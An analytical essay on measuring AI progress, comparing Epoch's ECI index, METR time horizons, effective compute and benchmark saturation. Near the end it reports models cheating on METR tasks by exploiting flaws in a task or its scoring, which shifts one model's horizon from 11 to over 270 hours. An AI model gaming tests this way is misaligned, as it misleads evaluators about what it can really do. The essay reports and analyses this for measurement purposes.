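If this is right, *A* and *C* are not separate factors, because buying more compute also raises *A*. A team that doubles its compute could appear to improve its algorithms without having a new idea. Ho and colleagues assumed that the saving is the same at every scale and said they had too little data to test this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also warns that much of the measured progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

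### Why task length might grow as a power of compute

A language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, falls as compute grows. If *L* is the loss minus the part that no model could remove, and *C* is compute, then *L* follows a power law: it is proportional to *C*^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Fogelson and colleagues derive both benchmark scores and time horizons from this relation.

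Suppose a model must get *T* words right in a row to answer a question, and treat each word as an independent chance to fail. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = e^(−*LT*)

This curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It stays near zero, climbs, and then flattens as it approaches 100%, as researchers have found with real benchmarks. The time horizon, by contrast, is inversely proportional to the chance of error if that chance is the same at every step. So if the chance of error falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as the same power.

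The table applies both formulas to an invented model with α = 0.154. This value follows from Fogelson and colleagues' statement that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute.

| Effective compute | Accuracy on a benchmark | Halvings of the error per step | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0 | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1.5 | 1 hour |
| 1 million | 79% | 3.1 | 2.9 hours |
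| 1 billion | 92% | 4.6 | 8.4 hours |
| 1 trillion | 97% | 6.1 | 24 hours |

The same steady improvement looks like a slowdown in the second column, a straight line in the third and exponential growth in the fourth. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, these patterns also appear over time. A composite index like ECI is meant to estimate something like the third column from many versions of the second.

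The derivation is idealised because it inherits the weaknesses of the constant-hazard model and treats a wrong word as if it were a wrong step in a long task. It explains why a power law is plausible, but the exponent has to come from measurements.

### Measuring the exponent

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments that themselves use compute. Both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, that can happen only if the horizon follows a power law, meaning that each extra percent of effective compute always lengthens it by the same percentage.

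They checked this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups. The Llama models departed from the usual balance of size and data because Meta trained all sizes on the same text, and correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The estimated exponent is 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long (1.5 doublings). One doubling takes about 4.6 times the compute, compared with 90 times in the idealised derivation.

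The evidence is weaker than the fit suggests. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores instead of running METR's tasks on them. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR normally does. Benchmark scores already follow an S-shaped curve in log compute, so converting them into horizons with a logistic formula tends to produce a power law, whatever the models would have done on long tasks. The curves also levelled off somewhat at the top, and a version of the model in which the exponent shrinks with scale fitted slightly better (97%). Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

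Given the exponent, the growth of METR's horizons since 2019 implies a growth rate for effective compute. Dividing out the growth in physical compute leaves algorithmic progress of about 3.5 times a year. This is close to the estimate from text prediction, but the 95% range on the horizon-based estimate is 2 to 37 times, so the match is weak evidence that the two measures agree.

Tadepalli uses this result to ask how fast time horizons would grow with no increase in training compute. He attributes 46% of horizon growth to algorithms. He calculates this share from Whitfill and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress and compute growth of 4.5 times a year (1.27/(1.27 + ln 4.5) = 0.46), so it is not a separate measurement. Their error range gives a share of 31% to 71%. As cross-checks, he gets 52% from the Rosetta Stone paper and 40% from the text-prediction estimate.

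He then applies the 46% to the trend since 2023, in which horizons double every 131 days. On that assumption, algorithms alone would double the horizon about every 285 days. But the 3.5 figure comes from the slower trend since 2019. If the exponent stays at 0.454 and compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms would have to contribute much more to produce the faster trends.

| Horizon doubling time | Growth in effective compute needed | Algorithmic progress needed | Share due to algorithms |
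|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 17 times a year | 3.4 times a year | 43% |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 70 times a year | 14 times a year | 62% |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 520 times a year | 105 times a year | 74% |

Progress of 105 times a year is hard to believe. More likely, the exponent is higher for reasoning models than for the Llama and Qwen models of 2024, or the recent horizon trend is too steep. These data are not enough to tell which.

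The algorithmic share also doesn't measure how much growth would continue if compute stopped growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, experiments need compute, so halving the growth of all research compute halves the growth of the horizon. When they add human researchers whose numbers keep growing, the same halving still cuts the horizon's growth by about 45%. Tadepalli's calculation, by contrast, assumes the algorithmic share of growth would continue with compute held fixed.

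### Points and doublings per tenfold increase

The usual conversion divides the yearly gain in capability by the yearly gain in effective compute. With physical compute growing 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold, or 1.18 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If ECI rises 15 points in that year, the gain is about 13 points per OOM. A 131-day doubling time is 2.8 doublings a year, or 2.4 per OOM. The table gives the results for the other estimates of algorithmic progress.

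| Algorithmic progress a year | OOMs of effective compute a year | ECI points per OOM | Horizon doublings per OOM (131 days) | Horizon doublings per OOM (89 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.18 | 12.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 6 times | 1.48 | 10.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 16 times | 1.90 | 7.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 60 times | 2.48 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to 6 to 13 index points, depending on an estimate that nobody can make precisely. The 16 and 60 are catch-up rates, so the last two rows are outer limits. The ratio of points to doublings is still the same in every row, 5.4 at the 131-day rate and 3.7 at the 89-day rate, because both columns have the same divisor in each row. Converting two units into effective compute before comparing them therefore gives the same answer as comparing them directly.

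A second kind of agreement is true by definition. Ho and colleagues' formula can be rewritten:

*k* ln *C* + *b* = *k* ln(*C* × e^(*b*/*k*))

The term e^(*b*/*k*) is the algorithmic multiplier, so the bracket contains effective compute. If algorithmic progress is estimated from the capability scale, the equation guarantees that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. The same is true of any forecasting model that assumes a fixed number of ECI points per OOM, so its index and its effective compute cannot disagree.

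Comparing models within one family by physical compute is a fairer test, because the algorithmic multiplier drops out. Ho and colleagues' average *k* is about 9 ECI points per OOM, and Whitfill and colleagues' exponent is 1.5 horizon doublings per OOM. Together they imply about 6 points per doubling, not far from the 5-point rule of thumb. A yearly gain of 15 points would then need 1.6 OOMs of effective compute, and so about 8.5-fold algorithmic progress per year, compared with 14-fold for the 131-day horizon trend. These two rates are compatible given the error ranges. But this is only modest evidence that ECI points and horizon doublings move together, because both studies rely on small families of older models, both include Llama 3.1, and many of the horizons were derived from benchmark scores.

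### The cleaner case of board games

In a board game, a researcher can hold the algorithm fixed, count the compute exactly and measure strength by who wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) does this for Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones used AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to train about 200 models of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved copies of the models during training, and each pair of copies trained on the same board size played 1,024 games.

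Over the range in which more compute helped, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. An agent with twice the compute of its opponent therefore leads by about 150 points, which the Elo formula converts to a 70% chance of winning, or roughly two games in three. Jones noticed that this resembles a contest in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Hilton later applied the same contest to task lengths. In it, a player with twice the compute wins exactly two-thirds of the time, which corresponds to 400 Elo points per tenfold increase.

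Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that a rating that rises in line with log compute is equivalent to playing strength that rises as a power of compute. In Hex, where each OOM of compute adds 500 Elo points, the power is 500/400, or 1.25, so strength grows somewhat faster than compute. The time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.454. With METR's typical slope of 0.85, that converts to about 155 Elo points per OOM against METR's tasks, less than a third of the gain in Hex.

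Even in Hex, the conversion from compute to playing strength holds only over part of the range. Below a minimum amount of compute, the agents play no better than at random, and once they play perfectly, more compute adds nothing. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones also found that an agent with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play, so training compute alone does not determine a player's strength. For the same reason, training compute is a poorer guide to the capability of reasoning models, which can use very different amounts of compute per answer.

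Researchers can build a similar scale for tasks without an opponent. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how to simulate two-player games from the results of agents that act alone, fit a Bradley–Terry model to the wins and set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero. As in Hex, the resulting ratings rise by a fixed number of points per OOM. The paper uses Elo because the agents' average scores need not improve smoothly with compute.

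## Testing the units against one another, and the 2024 speed-up

Many models have both a time horizon and an ECI score, so researchers can compare the two units without estimating compute. The two rank models in nearly the same order, and both show faster progress since 2024. They agree less on the size and date of the speed-up, and one doubling of the time horizon now corresponds to fewer ECI points than when Epoch launched the index. Both speed-ups may also come partly from changes in the test material, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence of faster progress than it appears.

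### Points per doubling since GPT-4

The launch figure of 5 points per doubling fitted the trends of the time. Epoch AI puts frontier progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At 5 points per doubling, those rates imply a doubling every seven to eight months before the change and every four months after it. In its original paper, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period since 2019 and about four months for 2024.

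Ho and colleagues got a similar rate by regression. They took the models that had both measurements, used a random 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked the line on the other 40%. On their scale, the result is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

One doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 of their units, or about 4.5 ECI points. The fit explained 85% of the variation in log horizons. Single benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62% across the 18 that shared enough models with METR's data.

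Current data give a lower rate. All ECI scores in the table below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, so only the METR figures change between versions.

| Step | METR figures used | ECI points | Doublings | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Original suite | 23.8 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 23.8 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 18.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
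| o3 to GPT-5 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | Time Horizon 1.1, March correction for Opus 4.6 only | 5.0 | 1.75 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | As above, with Opus 4.6 also corrected for noisy task lengths | 5.0 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The first two rows compare the same two models, but the rate falls from 5 ECI points per doubling to 4, entirely because METR changed its tasks. Epoch launched ECI while METR was still using its original suite, so applying the five-point rule to horizons from Time Horizon 1.1 mixes two versions of the unit. At 14 points a year, the five-point rule implies that horizons double every 130 days, while a rate of 4 implies that they double every 104 days.

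The later fall, from 4 to about 3, is harder to interpret. If it is real, each doubling of the time horizon needs less general progress than the last, so horizons would grow faster than exponentially if the index rose in a straight line. One possible reason is that developers have improved their models more on software, which makes up most of METR's suite, than on the wider set of skills in ECI. Another is that long tasks are not much harder than medium ones for a model that can already plan and correct its own mistakes.

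However, the fall could also come from error at the top of METR's range. The step from o3 to GPT-5 is less than one doubling, which is too little to give a reliable rate. For Opus 4.6, correcting for noisy task lengths or counting only private tasks brings the rate back to between 4.5 and 5. Its ECI score is also uncertain, with a 90% range of 153.3 to 156.6 points, which would put the rate anywhere from 1.9 to 3.7 even if METR's 12 hours were exact.

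Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes the fall in index points per doubling more suspicious. A doubling within that stretch should go with fewer index points than one above it. GPT-4o's horizon was about 5 minutes and o3's about two hours, so more than half of the doublings between them lie in the flat stretch. The rate should therefore have risen after o3, but on METR's standard figures it fell. Either the recent horizon estimates are too high, or software skills have pulled ahead of the index by enough to hide the effect. The first explanation needs fewer assumptions, and the best reading of the table seems to be 4 to 5 index points per doubling, with a wide margin of error.

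The two units mostly disagree only slightly on ranking. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's results on the original suite, where xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes and o3 had 1 hour 32 minutes. ECI has o3 ahead by 0.15 points, effectively a tie. The disagreement is larger for 80% horizons. METR gave o3 and Claude Opus 4 the same 20 minutes, while ECI has o3 ahead by 4 points, or more than three months of frontier progress.

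Gaps like this probably come from specialisation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On an index of software benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. At 4 points per doubling, the overall scores imply that Astra's time horizon is 1.4 times as long as Fable's, while the software scores imply that Fable's is 1.7 times as long as Astra's. Since METR's tasks are mostly software, the software index is probably safer to convert.

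### Predicting time horizons from an index

By spring 2026 the best models were close to the limit of METR's suite, and forecasters began using indices to estimate horizons that METR could not measure. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, did this for two Claude models. It used index values read off a chart in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of METR's horizons to the index.

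The fit was extremely close, with an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon. It predicted these horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

METR could not test the largest of these predictions. In May 2026 it put an early version of Mythos Preview on its chart at 16 hours or more, which is consistent with 40 hours but also with 17. The post had warned that METR would be unable to test this prediction, because very few of its tasks take more than 16 hours. The 80% predictions are well within the suite's range, so METR can test them.

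An R² of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will be closely correlated, and a small sample makes a high figure easier to get. Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.97 between METR's horizons and scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and attributed it partly to having only about ten models in common. A close fit to past models also doesn't show that the line continues beyond them.

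The public index, ECI, shows a smaller gain, with Opus 4.7 only 0.95 points above Opus 4.6. At 4 points per doubling, that would raise METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 14 hours for Opus 4.7, not 18.8. Anthropic's index uses mostly internal benchmarks, which may pick up gains that public tests miss or may give more weight to the skills Anthropic trains for.

The regression by Ho and colleagues allows a rough check on a model released after they published it. If Opus 4.6's ECI score is converted to their scale, the formula gives a horizon of about 6.5 hours. METR's standard figure is nearly twice that, but METR's figures with private tasks only (7 hours 11 minutes) and with the noise correction (7 hours 38 minutes) are close. (Epoch has added benchmarks and changed its fitting method since then, so this is not a strict test.)

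Naam argues that a horizon inferred from an index doesn't describe any real work, and his evidence comes from inside the AI companies. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. With a slope of 1, the October figures imply a 50% horizon of about three hours, far below the 19 and 40 hours predicted for models released in the spring.

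The measures seem to agree much better on the growth rate than on the level. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones in seven months. With the same slope, the horizon doubles every four to five months, about the pace that the five-point rule gives. Naam points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October, so this agreement may not hold at higher reliability. Good index scores also don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of them, including the two at the top of ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

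### The size and date of the 2024 speed-up

Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier on ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch describes the two results as consistent, and both speed-ups did occur in the same year. But six months is a long gap when the horizon doubles every few months, and the ECI speed-up was more than twice as large.

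If index progress became exactly 1.9 times as fast and horizon growth exactly 1.4 times as fast, each doubling of the horizon would go with about a third more index points after 2024 than before. The table of generations shows no such rise, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. METR's original paper suggested a larger speed-up in horizon growth, 75%, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four.

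The evidence is weakest for the period before the break, because few models from that time have reliable scores. In Epoch's data, scores rose 7 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in the year to March 2023, then less than 3 points over the next 14 months, to GPT-4o. If the trend includes the earlier jump, its slope is moderate before 2024 and then roughly doubles. Starting at GPT-4 makes the trend almost flat before 2024, so the speed-up looks several times larger. Epoch advises caution with ECI scores from before 2023, and its 90% range for GPT-4 is more than 9 points wide.

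The April date also fits poorly with the usual explanation that reasoning models caused the speed-up, because OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Models without reasoning had already begun to improve faster on ECI. They gained about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and about 11 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. Reasoning then added a further jump. When o1-mini came out, it scored about 4 points more than the best non-reasoning model of that month.

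Ho and colleagues tested how often their method detects a speed-up when there is none. They ran it on simulated scores from models that improved at a constant rate and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. It detected a speed-up in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. On the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just below the threshold of 2 that they had set for counting a speed-up.

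A false alarm rate of 38% makes a second measure valuable. If METR's data had the same rate and the two measures' errors were independent, both would show a false speed-up only about 14% of the time. If the same flaw affected both, they would usually give false alarms together, and the second measure would add little.

### Epoch's comparison of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful test of the speed-up so far. It uses four measures:

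- ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022.
- The natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from Time Horizon 1.1.
- A mathematics index, which Epoch built with item response theory from individual questions in several tests, including FrontierMath and two sets of competition problems.
- An index built in the same way from the machine-learning test WeirdML V2, with corrections for guessing and for questions on which a perfect score is impossible.

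Epoch fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a single straight line. Two allowed the pace to change, either by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models or by adding a break where it best fit the data. The other five bent upwards smoothly, ranging from a line with a small logarithmic term to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The time horizon is already on a log scale, so an exponential curve fitted to it means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

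A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the time horizon, it fitted all eight curves to models released up to January 2024 and measured each curve's error on later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process until the data ran out. The main score was the average error over the following six months, a period Epoch chose in advance.

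Epoch also ran the analysis on record-setting models, on the main numbered releases of three companies, and on two daily series of the best score available, to check whether its choice of models affected the result. One of the daily series draws a line between successive records so that releasing models more often doesn't look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same all four times. Epoch then tested whether the same curve would still win after dropping single models or short stretches of data, and counted any curve that ranked first in at least 5% of these tests as one of the best.

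The evidence for acceleration was strong for ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Overall, two lines fit best, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line gave the best predictions for WeirdML.

The study is much better at showing that the pace of progress changed than at showing what will happen next. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well, but they imply very different futures. Under the two-line curve, progress has moved to a new constant pace, while under the hyperbola it is still accelerating. Epoch says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate. The two-line curve also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch knew when it designed the study that reasoning models would matter, which a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known.

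The three positive results are also not fully independent. FrontierMath is part of ECI and a large part of the mathematics index, so the same scores raise both. The strongest corroboration within the study comes from METR's data, which are based on a different set of tasks and on human working times.

### Whether the agreement is an artefact

Sceptics object that the tests changed at the same time as the models. For the index, many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly covering mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In ECI's fit, benchmarks released since 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination (slope) of older ones, or about twice if the penalty on extreme slopes is removed.

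Item response theory is supposed to correct for steeper benchmarks, but the correction works only if all benchmarks measure the same single ability. Suppose models gain a constant 14 points a year in mathematics and coding and 6 points a year in everything else. If mathematics and coding make up 20% of the index before 2024 and 80% after it, progress on the index rises from 7.6 points a year to 12.4. This speed-up of more than 60% comes entirely from the change in what the benchmarks test. Steeper benchmarks strengthen the effect because their scores change a lot with small differences in ability, which gives them more weight in the fit.

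METR's suite also combines two kinds of tasks. About a quarter are short, simple software actions, and most of the rest come from a separate set of longer tasks with human timings. The success rate of the best models passed 25% at about the time their progress sped up. Long tasks may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than short tasks do, because they have many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Models improving at a steady rate could therefore appear to speed up when they moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

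Some independent evidence supports this. METR fits a single curve to both sets, so the result is a compromise between them, which would explain why Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell when METR marked all its short tasks as passed. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found has an effect in the same direction, since the best models crossed it in 2024 and early 2025.

The WeirdML result also fits the objection. WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination and no join between old and new tests, so it should show no artificial bend. But Epoch's own explanation predicts the same straight line, so the result cannot decide between the two accounts. Developers used reinforcement learning heavily on mathematics and code, where a computer can check answers automatically. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that this training did not target.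 The result is also weak evidence in itself, because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest bend reliably.

The timing slightly favours the sceptics, because progress on ECI sped up in April 2024, before reasoning models appeared and while many new benchmarks were being introduced. Epoch's explanation could still be right if developers were already training ordinary models harder on code and mathematics, and Epoch notes that several such changes happened within a few months. The five-month gap between the speed-up and the first reasoning models is weak evidence for either side, because so few models determine the slope before the speed-up.

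The artefact probably does not explain the whole speed-up on the index. Even if the full 1.5-fold difference in discrimination had affected the scores, a 1.9-fold speed-up would shrink only to about 1.3-fold. Cancelling it would take the twofold difference that appears when Epoch's penalty is switched off. The full difference is also unlikely to have affected the scores, because the method corrects for discrimination at least partly.

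Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes, have neither of these seams, and they also rose about twice as fast after May 2024 as before. Arena has its own problems, but it would be a coincidence if they caused a speed-up at the same time.

The two explanations also overlap. Developers trained models for mathematics and code while benchmark designers wrote more tests of both, partly because those tests still separated the best models. The speed-up would then be real for those skills, but both ECI and the time horizon would overstate the speed-up in general capability. This seems the most likely reading of the evidence, though it leaves open how much progress in other skills sped up.

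### A possible second speed-up

The same issue has come up again with data from late 2025 onwards. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation of Anthropic. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That comparison period already includes the 2024 speed-up, so this would be a second acceleration.

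Epoch's public data show a much smaller speed-up. The frontier on ECI rose by about 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then by about 18 points a year, or 1.2 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The data for public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The larger estimate depends on models that Anthropic has not released and on an index built mostly from its own benchmarks. Unreleased models could well reveal progress that the public data miss, but outsiders cannot check whether the mix of tests in that index changed over the same months. A change of that kind may have enlarged the speed-up of 2024.

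## Benchmark ceilings and false slowdowns

Changes in the test material can make progress look faster than it is or make steady progress look like a slowdown. A benchmark reaches its ceiling when too few items remain that the best models fail. Scores then level off, however fast the models are improving. METR's suite has also run short of hard items, but its time horizon estimates became unstable instead of leveling off. One model's estimate varied more than twentyfold depending on a single scoring decision.

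### How steady progress comes to look like a slowdown

Suppose the best model starts at 50% on a benchmark and its ability rises by one unit of log-odds a year, which means its odds of a correct answer grow 2.7-fold every year. The table shows its scores if every item is sound, and if 5% of the items are broken, so the benchmark marks even correct answers to them as wrong.

| Year | Score, all items sound | Gain in points | Score, 5% of items broken | Log-odds of that score | Gain in log-odds |
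|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | 47.5% | −0.10 | |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 69.5% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 83.7% | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 90.5% | 2.25 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 93.3% | 2.63 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 | 94.4% | 2.82 | 0.19 |

With sound items, the yearly gain in score shrinks from 23 points to 1 while progress stays constant. Converting scores to log-odds corrects this, since 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3% become 1, 2 and 3. But if broken items cap the score at 95%, the log-odds can't pass 2.94, so even an analyst who used log-odds would see progress appear to fall by four-fifths in five years.

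Dividing the score by 0.95 would recover the true ability, but only if the analyst knows that exactly 5% of the items are broken. In year 4, the true ability is 4. An analyst who assumes 4% broken items gets 3.5, and one who assumes 6% gets 4.9. An error of one item in a hundred therefore makes the estimate half a year of progress too low or almost a year too high.

Chance also affects the log-odds more when scores are near the top. On a 500-question test, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.32 at 98%. On a 43-question test, it is 0.3 at 50% and more than 1 at 98%, which would be enough to hide a year's progress.

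In this example the plateau comes entirely from the test, so it is not evidence of a limit on AI, even though an S-shaped curve fits such scores very well. Fitting an S-curve to a trend that has not yet started to level off is no safer. METR declined to do so for time horizons, partly because small differences in the early data can give very different upper limits.

Broken items are hard to notice while models still fail many sound ones. In the example, broken items cause about 10% of failures in year 0, 31% in year 2 and 75% in year 4. Auditors who look only at failures therefore find a larger share of broken items as a benchmark ages, even though its items have not changed.

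### SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model solves a problem if its fix passes tests it has not seen. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole benchmark), had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

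If no correct solution to those problems could pass, the highest honest score would be about 84%. A model that improved from solving 90% of the sound problems to solving 98% would rise from 75% to 82% on the benchmark. In log-odds, its measured gain would be 0.4 instead of the true 1.7. In practice, a model could honestly score above 84%, since a flawed test may still accept a correct solution that happens to take the expected form.

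OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even a flawed test, so this exposure raises scores while the flawed tests lower them. These effects can partly cancel out, so a score of 80% could come from a strong model held back by bad tests or from a weaker one that had memorized some of the fixes. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

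FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, had more widespread errors. Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026, after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had made its problem impossible to get right, the ceiling would have been 58%. Some were probably milder, and we can't tell from the 42% alone how far the errors lowered scores.

A correction like this can also create false progress. Suppose a tenth of the answers in a benchmark's key were wrong, and a model solves 60% of the problems. It scores 54% with the old key and 60% with the corrected one. Comparing an old model's score under the old key with a new model's score under the corrected key adds those six points to the apparent improvement. Scoring the old models again with the corrected key avoids this.

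When Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, launched in July 2025, the best score on its 50 problems was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in the corrected version, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The odds of solving a problem rose about 800-fold between the two scores, but this figure is rough because the set of problems changed.

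Tier 4 scores will show almost no progress from now on, however much models improve. A successor with ten times Astra's odds of solving each problem would be expected to score 99.8%, less than one problem above Astra's score. A plot of the tier's record score through 2027 will show a steep climb followed by a flat line.

### What happens when the long tasks run out

Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no upper limit. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR's fitted curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond them, so the horizon is an extrapolation. If the model passed every task, no finite horizon would fit best, because a longer one would always fit the results slightly better. A shortage of hard tasks, which makes a percentage score level off, can therefore make a time horizon rise sharply.

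METR's suite has very few long tasks. Its tasks run from a few seconds to about 30 hours, a range of roughly 15 doublings. If METR had spread its 228 tasks evenly over those doublings, about 14 would take 16 hours or longer, but only five do.

Five tasks is a very small sample, especially because a model tends to pass all of its attempts at a task or fail all of them. Suppose a model has an even chance of being able to do each of five 20-hour tasks, so that its true horizon is 20 hours. There is a 19% chance that it can do at least four of the five, in which case an estimate based on those tasks alone, with a slope of 0.85, would be 100 hours or more. There is also a 19% chance that it can do at most one, which would give an estimate of four hours or less. METR's fit also uses all the shorter tasks, which reduce these swings but provide little information about where a strong model starts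 to fail.

The published ranges widened as models approached this limit. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 spanned 2.1 doublings. For Opus 4.6 it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, equal to 10 to 15 months of progress at METR's recent rates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR described the benchmark as nearly saturated and did not take the central estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally.

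METR listed Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as 16 hours or more, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The bottom of that range is below the central estimate for Opus 4.6, so Mythos's horizon alone doesn't prove it was the better model. The comparison is somewhat firmer than the ranges imply, because both models attempted the same tasks and, as METR notes, their errors are correlated. METR still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

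Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widens them by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This is a bigger worry for the longest tasks, since METR has timed people on few of them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unreliable a single estimate can be near the upper limit of METR's task suite. In June 2026, METR's estimates for the model were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating, meaning runs in which the model exploited a flaw in a task or its scoring. The highest estimate is more than 4.5 doublings above the lowest, equivalent to about 20 months of progress at a doubling every 131 days. It is also about nine times the length of the longest task in the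 suite. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

A hypothetical example shows why the scoring rule matters so much. Suppose a model attempts five 20-hour tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on two and fails one.

| Treatment of the cheated tasks | Success rate | Horizon from these tasks alone (slope 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 2 of 5, or 40% | 12 hours |
| Leave them out | 2 of 3, or 67% | 45 hours |
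| Count them as successes | 4 of 5, or 80% | 102 hours |

METR normally rescores cheated runs. Counting them as failures is the cautious choice for measuring what a model can do without cheating, but it can understate ability, because a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Excluding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which overstates ability if models mostly cheat when they are stuck. Adding many more long tasks would shrink the difference between these treatments only if cheating were rare.

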